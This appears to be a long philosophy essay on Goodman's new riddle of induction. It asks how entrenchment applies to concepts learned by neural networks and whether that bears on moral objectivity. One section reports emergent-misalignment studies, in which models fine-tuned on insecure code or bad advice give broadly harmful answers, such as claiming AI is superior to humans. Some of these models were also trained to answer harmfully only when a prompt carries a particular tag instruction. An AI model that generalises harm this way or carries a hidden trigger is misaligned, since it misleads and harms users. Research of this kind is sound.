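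In *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Dialectica, 2021), Jared Warren defends Jackson by distinguishing two kinds of grue-speaker. The first means what we mean by "similar" but believes that looking at emeralds affects their colour. She disagrees with us about physics, and we have a great deal of evidence against her. The second accepts all our physics but uses "similar" in her own way. She is therefore talking about something else, and Warren thinks her predictions will also fail. Suppose that for her t was the start of 2020. Her counterfactuals lead her to predict that an emerald first examined in 2021 will be blue, but when she looks at it, it is green. If she moves t to 2022 and then to 2023, the same thing happens again.

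Goodman could answer that "the same thing will happen again" is another induction, which we have not yet justified. But Warren objects more generally to redefining the terms of a criterion. A criterion may concern what we do, "not what we say about what we do", and redefining the words used to state it does not change what we do. The criteria that appeal to colour meters and apes are of this kind. If Warren is right, step 2 of Goodman's method is unfair, and his argument that every rival criterion is really entrenchment fails.

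### Projecting things that have nothing in common

Thorn and Schurz instead ask which projections would be reliable under ideal conditions, where the sample is random and the intrinsic properties of things do not change with the choice of sample. A property is intrinsic if it depends only on how the thing itself is. Being green is intrinsic, but being grue is not, because it depends partly on when somebody examined the thing.

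In their simulations, each domain had 10,000 objects. The program chose at random which objects had a property G, then drew a sample of 100. Over a million trials for each frequency of G, the share of Gs in the sample was on average close to the share in the domain. The average difference was largest when half the objects were G, and even then it was just under 0.04. The program then tested a grue-like property, which an object has if it is in the sample and is G, or is outside the sample and is not G. When every object is G, all the objects in the sample have the grue-like property and none of the other 9,900 do. The share is then 1 in the sample but 0.01 in the whole domain, so the projection is almost as wrong as it could be.

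The objects that had G were the ones the program had picked, so they need not have had anything else in common. A clerk could tick 3,000 of 10,000 emeralds in a ledger at random, and a fair sample of 100 would still give a good estimate of how many he had ticked. Gerrymandered classes like this are therefore projectible, even though nobody has projected them before and their members share no real likeness.

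Ideal conditions do not block every bad prediction. Suppose every emerald has a slightly different mass and we sample a hundred of them. We can define a predicate that applies to anything that is blue or has one of the hundred sampled masses. Every emerald in the sample satisfies it because of its mass, and each would have had that mass even if nobody had sampled it, so the predicate also passes Jackson's test. Projecting it would lead us to expect that the other emeralds are blue. Thorn and Schurz add rules to exclude such cases. Roughly, we should not project a predicate if our evidence that the sampled things satisfy it comes from a narrower predicate that we know has a different frequency outside the sample.

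Thorn and Schurz also compared natural and unnatural ways of sorting objects. They gave each of a million objects four measurable qualities and scattered the objects around eight prototypes, much as animals cluster into species. One scheme divided the range of a single quality into eight equal intervals, and the other grouped the sampled objects that were most alike. The groups based on similarity gave more accurate estimates with small samples, but the advantage disappeared with large ones. They call the difference small but expect it to matter to creatures that must act on little evidence. This gives some support to Quine's idea that selection favours sound standards of similarity, but the program already contained a measure of similarity, and a follower of Goodman would ask where that measure came from.

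She would also ask who decides which properties are intrinsic. Thorn and Schurz reply that being intrinsic is not relative to a speaker, so someone who thinks that grue is intrinsic and green is not has made a factual mistake. They say common sense and science support them, but science relies on induction. They accept this reliance because they are explaining why some inductions are better than others, rather than answering someone who doubts them all.

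### Natural properties and why they should matter

David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real likenesses among things whether or not anyone has a word for them. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, quotes his claim that such properties "ground the objective resemblances and the causal powers of things", and had defended a similar view in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). Lewis allowed degrees of naturalness. The fundamental properties of physics are perfectly natural, green is less so, and grue is much less natural than green. "All emeralds are green" is a better hypothesis to project than "All emeralds are grue" because green things are more alike than grue things are. On this account, the naturalness of green explains why people have long projected "green".

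Goodman would say that "natural" picks out green and not grue only if we read it in the customary way. Lewis faced a similar argument from Putnam, who claimed that almost any consistent theory can be made true by reinterpreting its words. Lewis replied that our words have to refer to natural properties, and that this is a condition any interpretation must meet, whereas Putnam had treated it as one more sentence to reinterpret.

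Shamik Dasgupta raises a harder question in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018). If some properties are natural in Lewis's sense, why would it be better to theorise and predict with them? He defines another ranking, graturalness, on which grue comes near the top and green near the bottom. If we should prefer natural properties because they match the world's natural structure, we should equally prefer gratural properties because they match its gratural structure. Calling one ranking "natural" doesn't help. Lewis had joked that being called Armstrong does not give anyone mighty biceps, and Dasgupta thinks that a name likewise does not give a property of properties authority over our theories. His own explanation is that natural properties are the ones we prefer, which makes their value depend on us, much as Goodman's entrenchment does.

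Sider replies that an alternative meaning for a word threatens objectivity only if it could do the same job and is at least as natural as the meaning we actually use. Whether an appletini, a drink of apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass, is a martini does not seem an objective question, since English speakers could have used "martini" more narrowly and the word would have served its purpose just as well. But suppose Mars has exactly one lithium atom. We could define "lithium-minus" as all lithium except that atom, and then "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus. This does not make the existence of lithium on Mars any less objective.

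Sider then considers the claim "Scientists ought to look for laws". Dasgupta could point to an alternative meaning of "ought" on which scientists should look for regularities among gratural properties. But Sider assumes that any correct account of "ought" here will mention natural properties, and he says the alternative meaning is so much less natural that we can ignore it. He does not have a full account of this "ought", but he sketches one possibility, that we ought to look for laws in natural terms because many such laws are true in our world.

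Sider admits that this defends the value of naturalness by appeal to naturalness. His aim is to show that someone who already believes in natural properties can reasonably resist Dasgupta, and he says he is not trying to persuade "a fence-sitter". His reply is therefore of limited use to someone still choosing between Lewis and Goodman.

Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, addresses undecided readers and argues that Dasgupta's question applies to anti-realists too. If realists have to explain why natural properties are the ones to theorise with, anti-realists have to explain why preferred properties are. Anti-realists may answer that our preferences explain the value of these properties, but then they have to say why a value counts only if it has an explanation. Andrews concludes that both sides have to accept something without explanation, and that realists may accept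 the value of natural properties this way.

He lists Goodman's view as one of the anti-realist positions to which his argument applies. In Goodman's case the question is why we should predict with the predicates that earlier speakers used. Goodman would feel no need to answer, since he thought agreement with our practice was justification enough. But someone who stops there cannot demand a further explanation from Lewis. The exchange favors neither natural properties nor past use, since Andrews has not shown that natural properties exist and Dasgupta has not shown that past use gives predicates their value.

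### Which class did people project?

Dorst grants Goodman everything so far, including his method for eliminating rivals. The main objection starts from Goodman's view that classes of things, the extensions of predicates, become entrenched. To tell whether the class of green things is better entrenched than the class of grue things, we need to know which class people picked out when they made predictions with the word "green".

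People have nearly always used "green" for things that are both green and grue. Parents teach the word by pointing to a Christmas tree, a lawn and an emerald, all of which are grue as well as green. They can add that "green" covers whatever is the same colour as these, but a child who matches things by "schmolor" would take that to mean whatever is grue. Goodman rejected the kind of explanation Quine offered, which assumes that all human minds group things alike.

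The fact that English speakers have agreed about "green" for centuries doesn't help either. By "green", John might mean green, Matt might mean grue, and Marc might mean something that switches to red after t. They would have agreed about every example so far. Inferring from this that they will go on agreeing is an induction of the kind we were trying to justify. Dorst asks only whether people apply the word to the same things, not whether your experience of green might be like my experience of blue. Goodman's theory needs an answer to his question.

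He considers what Goodman could say in reply:

- **Some things have to count as clear.** Goodman wrote that philosophers can explain nothing unless they take something as understood, and he might take it as understood that English speakers mean the same class by "green". Dorst answers that the same arguments cast doubt on which classes people talk about and on which classes matter in nature, so it is arbitrary to treat only the first as clear.
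- **There is no general criterion, but we can still tell "green" from "grue".** Goodman and Ullian tried to undermine every difference between these two words in particular, apart from their history.
- **Each person can rely on her own past use.** I may not know what others meant by "green", but surely I know what I meant.

The last reply leads to a puzzle from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks me for 68 plus 57, and I answer 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" I have always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. So, according to the sceptic, I should answer 5 if I want to stick to my old meaning. Every sum I had done before fits both functions.

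I could say that I learned a rule: make a heap for each number, put the heaps together, and count the result. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" I meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps if either had at least 57 things in it. He can reinterpret any other rule I cite in the same way. He concludes that nothing about my past made it true that I meant plus.

Dorst argues that Goodman ends up in the same position. Goodman tried to show that "green" and "grue" differ in no relevant way except how often people have used them. Dorst objects that people cannot have used one more than the other unless the two already differ, and asks, "History of use of what?" Goodman cannot assume that someone has solved Kripke's puzzle either, because telling "green" from "grue" is one instance of it, and any solution would already distinguish them.

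Kripke remarked that Goodman's riddle seems to take the extensions of "green" and "grue" for granted. The previous section gave an example of this problem, in which Goodman's theory could not determine whether "cruel" picked out the same class in Elizabethan London as it does now. If Dorst is right, the theory cannot determine this for "copper" or "green" either.

Dorst leaves open whether we should accept this conclusion. He suspects that Goodman's method proves too much, since with enough reinterpretation one could claim that any two things share all their features. There may be a difference between "green" and "grue" that we cannot put into words, although Goodman would deny that such a difference makes sense. Dorst says that if something has gone wrong, we should be able to find it.

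Warren's complaint about reinterpretation may well explain what went wrong. He replies to Kripke's sceptic that when I add, I carry out a particular procedure, and redescribing it as a "quaddition" procedure does not change what I do. But Goodman cannot use this reply without weakening his own case. If unusual readings of a criterion are fair, he can use them against Jackson and Lewis, but Dorst can also use them to show that nobody knows which classes have become entrenched. If they are unfair, "green" has a definite history, but Goodman loses his main reason for saying that every other explanation of projectibility is really entrenchment.

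### Where this leaves the comparison with cruelty

The defender of moral concepts can keep her premise unchanged only if Goodman is right that past use makes a predicate projectible. If Quine is right, inherited standards of likeness make "green" projectible, and our long use of the word is one result of those standards. She could then argue that both colour and moral concepts depend on shared human reactions. Many people wince, for example, when they see someone torment a dog. But she would need evidence that standards for cruelty are as widely shared as those for colour.

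Jackson's test does not depend on how a predicate has been used in the past. Suppose a neighbour sees someone torment a dog before t. The act would still have been cruel if nobody had seen it until later, or at all. "Cruel" therefore passes the test, while its grue-like rival, which applies to cruel acts examined before t and kind acts not examined before t, fails. This removes the complaint that "cruel" is fit for prediction only because of our habits of speech. But "cruel" might still depend on our attitudes, because the test covers only what would change if nobody had examined the act, not if nobody had minded it.

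Thorn and Schurz's conditions for projectibility are easier to meet than the defender would like. Given a fair sample, we could estimate how common cruel acts are even if they shared nothing except being called cruel, as long as the choice of sample did not affect which acts we call cruel. But "ticked" is projectible on the same terms for the emeralds that the clerk ticked at random, and nobody thinks that this makes being ticked an objective feature of emeralds in any interesting sense. If the conditions are this easy to meet, the defender cannot infer much about the standing of moral concepts from the projectibility of "cruel".

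Lewis's view is the most serious problem for her. If natural properties ground projection, "conducts electricity" has support that does not come from us, but "cruel" has such support only if cruel acts share a real likeness. And if Dorst's objection succeeds, "copper" and "cruel" are equally badly off, since no fact settles which class people have been projecting with either word. That equality does not help a companions-in-guilt argument, which needs a companion in good standing.

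The litmus reading of Goodman is much weaker. Unless Kripke's sceptic is right, a record of past use may still distinguish the predicates we accept for prediction, and both "conducts electricity" and "cruel" have such records. But "conducts electricity" could owe its record to a real likeness among the things it describes, and "cruel" to a shared human reaction.

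## What counts as past use for a concept learned by a neural network?

Goodman wrote about communities of speakers. People have made predictions with "copper" and "cruel" for many generations, and a neural network took no part in that history. A learned concept is a way of sorting inputs that a network acquires in training and applies to new cases. To apply Goodman's theory to such a concept, we have to decide whose past use counts.

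The obvious candidate for past use is the human predictions in the network's training text. Two others are the network's weight updates, the small changes that training makes to its numerical settings, and the design choices its builders made before training, which affect how it generalises. The training text fits Goodman's definition best, though it can't do everything he wanted entrenchment to do.

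### Human predictions in the training text

Entrenchment comes from actual projections, and people have written down a vast number of them. An electrician predicts in a manual that a copper wire will carry a current. An advice columnist warns a reader that a man who is cruel to his dog will be cruel to her. Both are projections in Goodman's sense, and both may appear in a language model's training text.

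Since classes become entrenched rather than words, a learned concept that picks out the same acts as "cruel" is as entrenched as "cruel" from the start, even though the network made none of the earlier predictions. Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, which recasts Goodman's theory for machine learning, points out that the projections that count include those of the culture and not just the individual's. A child who learns "green" in the morning can make predictions with it in the afternoon without a record of her own, and on this view a network is in the same position.

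The comparison is inexact because training does not separate predictions from the many sentences that use "cruel" to blame someone or tell a story. The comparison also assumes that the network's concept applies to the same cases as ours, which we can check only for the cases we have tried.

The text also contains evidence that Goodman had no reason to consider. Nobody can examine the emeralds of 2060 today, but people have already written about the future, and when they mention emeralds there, they call them green. For a program that predicts text, those sentences fit the hypothesis that people call emeralds green whatever the date, and count against the hypothesis that they write "blue" for emeralds dug up after 2050. So past projections give the network evidence about how people use "green", whereas for Goodman's speakers they are only a custom. The same is true of "cruel", since people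 have set stories in distant centuries and invented worlds where tormenting an animal is still cruel.

A more careful rival hypothesis, however, fits every sentence in the training text, including the sentences about the future. On this hypothesis, people use "green" and "cruel" in the familiar way in everything they write before the network's training ends, and afterwards they swap "green" with "blue" and "cruel" with "kind". Something other than the text must explain why the network does not follow this hypothesis.

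### The network's own history

During training, a language model processes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Since each prediction goes from words the model has processed to one it has not, we might count the predictions as projections and the parameter updates as a record of past use.

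The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave some support to this in *Learning and Projectibility* (1994), where he doubted that language is as central to induction as Goodman made it. Children learn to walk downstairs, and animals learn to hunt, without any words for what they are doing. Artificial predicates like grue cause animals no trouble, he wrote, "because they are not considered". He wanted to ask which mechanisms of learning are fit for projection, rather than which concepts or laws.

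Suppes proposed a running score for each mechanism. It starts at 0.5, and after each prediction the new score is

(1 − θ) × old score + θ if the prediction was right, or (1 − θ) × old score if it was wrong.

The number θ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results lose weight. If θ is 0.1, one success raises the score from 0.5 to 0.55, and a failure after that lowers it to 0.495. Suppes and Lin Liang applied the measure to several neural network models on sorting tasks. One model did very well, but only after many trials, and simpler models often beat it early on. A model that had learned one task well often did poorly when switched to another.

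A network's training history is a record of success, whereas Goodman's record of past use also includes failed predictions. A weight update after a bad prediction makes the network less likely to repeat it. Goodman's theory also requires a predicate that somebody has projected, but an update changes millions of numbers, none of which is labelled "green". Dorst's question, "History of use of what?", is therefore even harder to answer for a network than for a person. The updates are better seen as the way a network takes up the human record of use than as a second record of the same kind.

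### Design choices and the no-free-lunch theorems

In his foreword to the 1983 edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Hilary Putnam stressed that Goodman's ordering of hypotheses is historical, not innate. It depends on what people have actually projected, so people with the same brains but different pasts could rank hypotheses differently. A network's design is more like the innate standards of likeness that Quine appealed to. Before the network processes any text, its builders choose how many layers it has, the starting values of its parameters and how large each adjustment is, and these choices affect how it generalises.

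Every network needs some such built-in preference. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first proved in the 1990s, make this precise. Suppose a program has to sort animals as dangerous or harmless by whether they have stripes, wings and a tail, which gives eight possible combinations of features. We give the program the right answer for six combinations and ask it to predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all consistent with the answers it was given. Whatever the program predicts, it will be right about both combinations in one of the four cases, about one combination in two cases, and about neither in the last. Its average accuracy over the four cases is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

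The theorem extends this to any learning method and any number of cases. Averaged over all possible concepts, every method is right half the time about the cases outside its training data. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, sketches the proof. For any concept that a method learns well, there is a second concept that agrees with it on all the training data and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. Lauc remarks that every "green" concept has a "grue" partner of this kind. The method receives the same data in both cases and so makes the same predictions, which means its accuracy on new cases is as far below one half for the second concept as it is above one half for the first.

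Researchers in machine learning, including Wolpert, have usually linked the no-free-lunch theorems to Hume's doubts about induction. Lauc thinks the theorems are closer to Goodman's new riddle, because they imply that the same experience supports far too many conclusions, not that we can learn nothing from it. He restates the riddle in the same form as the theorems, saying that any inductive strategy has an average accuracy of 0.5 over all possible languages. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, he adds that programs that sort unlabelled data face a related problem, because they need a measure of similarity, which both Goodman and Quine found hard to explain.

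The match is good but not perfect, because Goodman needed only one rival to "green", whereas the theorem averages over every possible concept with equal weight. Lauc notes that if we restrict the set of concepts, the result holds for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. The tasks people give networks are not an even sample of all conceivable tasks, which is why networks can do much better than chance. So the theorems show that a learner needs some preference among concepts, but not whether it should prefer green or grue. Lauc suggests that we might use Goodman's entrenchment to restrict the set, but does not work out how.

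The history of a network's design entrenches neither "copper" nor "cruel". Engineers keep designs that have generalised well on earlier tasks, much as natural selection may have kept sound standards of likeness, but the projection they make is something like "this design will work on the next task". This history also gives no reason to treat the two predicates differently, because the same layers and update rule produce the network's concepts of conductivity and cruelty.

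### Odds that observations cannot change

Bayesian reasoning shows where a preference for green over grue has to come from. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before looking at the data and revises it afterwards. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the data on the second).

Suppose a gemmologist begins with odds of 999 to 1 that all emeralds are green rather than all grue. She then examines 20 emeralds before t, and all of them are green. She was certain to get this result whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 999 to 1. Examining 20,000 emeralds before t would not change them either. If she had started at 1 to 999, the same evidence would have left her as confident that emeralds first examined after t will be blue as she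 now is that they will be green.

If only half of all emeralds were green, the chance that 20 picked at random would all be green is one in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Even if she had begun with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of this hypothesis, the same 20 stones would turn them into about 1,050 to 1 in favour of "all emeralds are green". Evidence can overturn a strong preference between hypotheses if they disagree about what she has examined, but it can't change even a weak one if they agree. Training does not literally calculate odds, but when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, any learner's preference between them comes from something other than the data.

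### Preferences learned from other data

A preference that exists before a learner sees one set of data may still have been learned from another. Kemp and colleagues, who brought overhypotheses into Bayesian modelling in 2007, showed how this can happen with their model of the bags of marbles.

Take β, the stack's share of black marbles, as 0.5, and suppose a learner starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the bags are well mixed (α = 10) rather than nearly uniform (α = 0.1). After k black marbles in a row from one bag, the chance that the next is black is

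(αβ + k) / (α + k).

Multiplying these chances for k = 0 up to k = 9 gives the probability that a bag of ten is entirely black, which is about 0.436 if α is 0.1 and about 0.011 if α is 10. One all-black or all-white bag therefore shifts the odds towards uniformity by a factor of about 40. After two uniform bags, the learner's odds in favour of uniformity should be about 1.6 to 1, and after three they should be about 65 to 1.

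Russell had proposed something similar in logical form. One of his higher-level rules is roughly that if many gems of one type share a colour, then all gems of that type do. Sapphires and rubies support it. Diamonds come in many colours, so they do not meet the rule's condition and do not count against it. But if we count as a colour a version of "grue" whose date passed years ago, the rule has counterexamples. A machine can test rules like this on evidence about other gems before it applies them to emeralds.

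Neither approach can rule out a grue-like scheme whose date is still in the future. But Kemp and colleagues' model roughly describes what happens when developers take a language model trained on human text and train it further on a few thousand new examples. How the network uses the new examples depends on what it learned from the human text. Much of its "prior" is therefore historical, like Goodman's ordering, though the part that comes from the network's design is not.

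### From insecure code to harmful advice

One line of experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network, shows how far a network will project an evaluative concept from a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as world leader. Some answers were harmful in quite different ways, such as asserting that AI is superior to humans or that women are biologically inferior. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

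The training examples fit at least two rules, just as every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue." One rule is to give flawed answers to requests for code, and another is to give bad answers to any request. The models behaved to some extent as if they had learned the broader rule.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues used. Models in one control learned from secure code written in reply to the same requests. Models in the other learned from the same insecure code as before, but the users asked for it explicitly and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models seemed well behaved on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone does not explain the spread. It seems to matter whether the code harms someone who asked for help or gives a teacher what she wanted, and words like "deceitful" and "helpful" mark that sort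 of difference. However, *Conditional misalignment* also reports that the models trained on teaching requests gave misaligned answers when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble those requests, so the teaching frame had limited the misalignment to similar contexts without removing it.

Later work produced the effect without training on code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models, each trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions outside its own subject, eight times each. Misaligned answers made up 26.8 per cent of the total after medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after sports training. Most answers were acceptable, so even here the models had not simply adopted the broad rule.

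### Harm that needs a trigger

Models can also learn a rule that depends on a trigger in the prompt. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on harmful advice. Every request in the training data ended with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. Saxena asked the models eight open questions with and without this instruction, and GPT-4o scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

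| Training data | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Medical advice | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Financial advice | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25 | 40.0 |
| Financial advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75 | 21.25 |
| Financial advice | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25 | 32.5 |
| Sports advice | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5 | 25.0 |
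| Sports advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Sports advice | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 | 26.25 |

This is a grue-like pattern. We could call a way of answering "trigger-bad" if it is bad when the request mentions the tags and good otherwise. All the medical examples fit both "answer badly" and "answer trigger-badly", and the models learned to answer in a way close to trigger-bad. This is probably because their earlier training included many ordinary requests with good answers, which was evidence against answering badly everywhere. Goodman's grue case has no such evidence, because nobody has yet examined anything after t.

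The switch also responded to similar wording. When Saxena rephrased the instruction about tags, the rate for Qwen fell from 21.8 per cent but stayed at 10 per cent or more. Another version of Qwen was trained on requests to begin its answer with the words "it looks like a duck". It gave misaligned answers 17.5 per cent of the time with that phrase and 23.8 per cent with "it quacks like a duck". So even a rule with an arbitrary condition can spread to cases that resemble the condition. Someone who tests such a model only with ordinary questions could also wrongly credit it with our concept of harm, because the questions never reach the exception in its concept.

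### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

If networks reach the broad rule more easily than the narrow one, they have something like a ranking of hypotheses. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that they do. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's group found general misalignment much easier to reach than misalignment on the training topic alone, as measured by efficiency and stability.

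Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution themselves. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the adjustments rose and fell during training. They found no run that learned the financial examples at least as well as another run and gave clearly better answers elsewhere. In most of their tests, the better a model had learned its narrow examples, the more misaligned its other answers were. They allow that all their runs may have reached the same solution, in which case their method could have missed a narrower one.

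*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, based on similarity between prompts, that should interest readers of Quine. A language model represents each prompt internally as a list of numbers, so we can measure how close two prompts are by comparing their lists. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training examples. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to the more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Models without the fine-tuning showed almost no such pattern.

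The harmful behaviour spread mostly to prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training examples. The model's standard of similarity resembles Quine's "innate spacing of qualities", except that the model learned it largely from human text. If this is right, past use does affect which generalisation a network makes, but through this learned standard of similarity.

### Which concept did the models project?

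The evidence fits the view that the models have a concept of bad conduct and project it readily, but some of them may have learned a concept closer to "things people disapprove of" than to "cruel" or "harmful". One training set that produces emergent misalignment contains nothing harmful, only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues compared how fine-tuning changed a model's internal representations and found that bad medical advice and unpopular tastes shifted them in much the same direction (a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical). In another model, bad medical advice and insecure code shifted them in unrelated directions (−0.04).

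The form of the examples matters as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same meaning, and made similar changes to other training data. These changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. A person who learned from the examples that deceiving patients is acceptable would presumably learn it from either form.

Some of the effect may have nothing to do with evaluative concepts. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry answers posted online and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as one would expect if the models were learning to give bad answers. But the upvoted answers caused some too, perhaps because any further training can weaken what a model learned earlier about safe behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes results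 that depended on trivial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers found that the length of the answers largely explained this.

A single misalignment score can also hide differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently in detail. Researchers may therefore be using "misaligned" as a label for several learned concepts rather than one.

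With these qualifications, the experiments support the modest claim that networks trained on human text readily extend evaluative distinctions to subjects far from the examples, partly because of what they learned from earlier text to treat as similar. A defender of moral concepts can use this against someone who thinks that "cruel", unlike "conducts electricity", gives a network no pattern to generalise.

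These results do not show that anything is cruel. In most of these studies, another language model decides which answers are harmful. Li and colleagues checked their judge by comparing 200 of its ratings with human ones, and found a correlation of 0.60. This score measures agreement with human standards, and none of these experiments compared those standards with moral facts. An error theorist would expect the same results, since people have written a great deal about cruelty whether or not anything is cruel. Similarly, a model could learn from horoscopes to describe a new Capricorn as cautious, even if the stars have no influence on her character.

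## How does the argument get from past use to moral objectivity?

Someone may accept that a network extends "cruel" to new cases as readily as it extends "conducts electricity" and still deny that the moral concept is objective. She objects that the network can identify new cases of cruelty only because people have used the word in a certain way, and that a concept that depends on habits of speech is not objective.

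A limited search found no published reply to this complaint that starts from Goodman's theory, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. A predicate is projectible because people have projected it, or another predicate with the same extension, in the past.
2. What people have projected depends on their minds, for example on what they noticed and cared about.
3. Both points hold equally for the physical and the moral concepts that a network learns from human text.
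4. So if dependence on past use stops the moral concepts from being objective, it stops the physical ones too.
5. The physical concepts are objective.
6. So dependence on past use does not stop the moral concepts from being objective.

The argument's first step is the claim that past use makes predicates projectible. This claim is disputed, and anyone who rejects it can reject the argument. Quine and Lewis offered rival explanations of projectibility, and Scorzato adds that it is unclear when a past hypothesis counts as the same as one we hold now.

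Those who accept Goodman's entrenchment theory have good reason to extend it to moral words, since his riddle concerns the projection of any predicate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* points out. People have probably made many more predictions with "copper" than with "cruel", but the two words don't compete, so "cruel" only has to be better entrenched than its own grue-like rivals.

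The fourth step is less secure, because it assumes that dependence on past use is enough by itself to make a concept not objective. The critic could say instead that a concept is not objective if past use is its only support, and that experiments also support "conducts electricity" but not "cruel". The argument works only if she is wrong about this, or if she objected only to dependence on past use.

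### Wrong and grong

A moral version of "grue" shows how Goodman's theory applies to morals. An act is **grong** if it is examined before time t and is wrong, or if it is not examined before time t and is permissible. Examining an act means looking at what somebody did and judging it.

Suppose a magistrate has heard five hundred cases in which someone tormented an animal for fun, and has correctly judged every one of these acts wrong. She examined them all before t, so they are all grong too. Her cases therefore fit both "Tormenting animals for fun is always wrong" and "Tormenting animals for fun is always grong". The two hypotheses conflict over acts that nobody examines before t, because the second implies that those acts are permissible.

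Goodman's rule excludes "grong" just as it excludes "grue". People have long expected new cases of theft or torment to be wrong because earlier ones were, and nobody has ever formed such an expectation using "grong". The hypothesis about wrongness therefore overrides its rival. The date in the definition of "grong" is not a reason to exclude it, because the symmetry between "green" and "grue" also holds between "wrong" and "grong".

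"Grong" may still seem more absurd than "grue". Emeralds dug up after t could turn out to be blue, however unlikely that is. But if two acts are alike in what the person did, why, and to whom, it seems impossible for one to be wrong and the other permissible because a magistrate examined one of them sooner. A follower of Goodman can treat this conviction as a very well entrenched overhypothesis that acts alike in all other respects are alike in wrongness. She would add that a speaker of "grong" could believe that such acts are alike in grongness, so our preference for the usual version still depends on the history of the words.

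Entrenchment is much less useful in the moral disputes people actually have. A vegetarian and a butcher both use the old words "wrong" and "permissible". They disagree about whether killing a pig for food is wrong, and comparing the histories of those words cannot settle that.

Calling the magistrate's cases true is also contentious. An error theorist thinks all five hundred of her judgements are false, so on his view the first case violated the hypothesis about wrongness and entrenchment is irrelevant. The defender of moral concepts could insist that some of the judgements are true, but the error theorist denies this. Alternatively, the defender could count a judgement as true when it meets shared standards. Goodman's rule then applies, but it supports only shared-standard objectivity.

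### A word's standing and a thing's properties

On Goodman's theory, the word "green" is fit for prediction because of how people have used it. It does not follow that emeralds are green because of how people have used the word. If people had never had words for colours, nobody could have projected "green", but emeralds would still have reflected the same light.

The critic argues that because past use makes the word "cruel" projectible, cruelty itself is not objective. That would follow only if past use also made acts cruel.

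Putnam's argument that science depends on values has a similar gap, according to Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*. Putnam pointed out that scientists choose between theories partly by asking which is simpler or more coherent, and these are values. He concluded that without such values we would have no facts at all. Bergström accepts for the sake of argument that scientists rely on values in this way. He then asks what this means for a particular claim, that smoking causes cancer, and separates three possibilities:

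- Scientists accept the claim partly because they value coherence.
- The claim cannot be true unless coherence is valuable.
- The value of coherence is evidence for the claim.

Bergström argues that Putnam's observation implies only the claim about what scientists accept. Medical researchers do not cite the value of coherence when they argue that smoking causes cancer. If smoking does cause cancer, it does so because of how our bodies are built, whether or not coherence has any value. He adds that a small child can truly say that it is raining without knowing anything about scientific practice.

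The same reasoning applies to emeralds, with the past use of "green" in place of the value of coherence. Past use influences which hypothesis a gemmologist accepts, but it doesn't affect what colour the emeralds are.

Putnam could close the gap with the theory of truth he held in the 1980s, that a claim is true if it would be rationally acceptable under ideal conditions. On that theory, standards for accepting claims help to settle which claims are true. Bergström points out that calling a statement true would then mean saying that people ought to accept it, which is an evaluation. Putnam also held that "Snow is white" is equivalent to "It is true that snow is white", so even "Snow is white" would be an evaluation. Bergström would rather deny the equivalence, and Putnam had given up this theory of truth by 1994. The theory also wouldn't help much with morality, because a moral claim would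 be true only if everyone under ideal conditions ought to accept it, and Bergström thinks Putnam never showed that any moral claim meets this condition.

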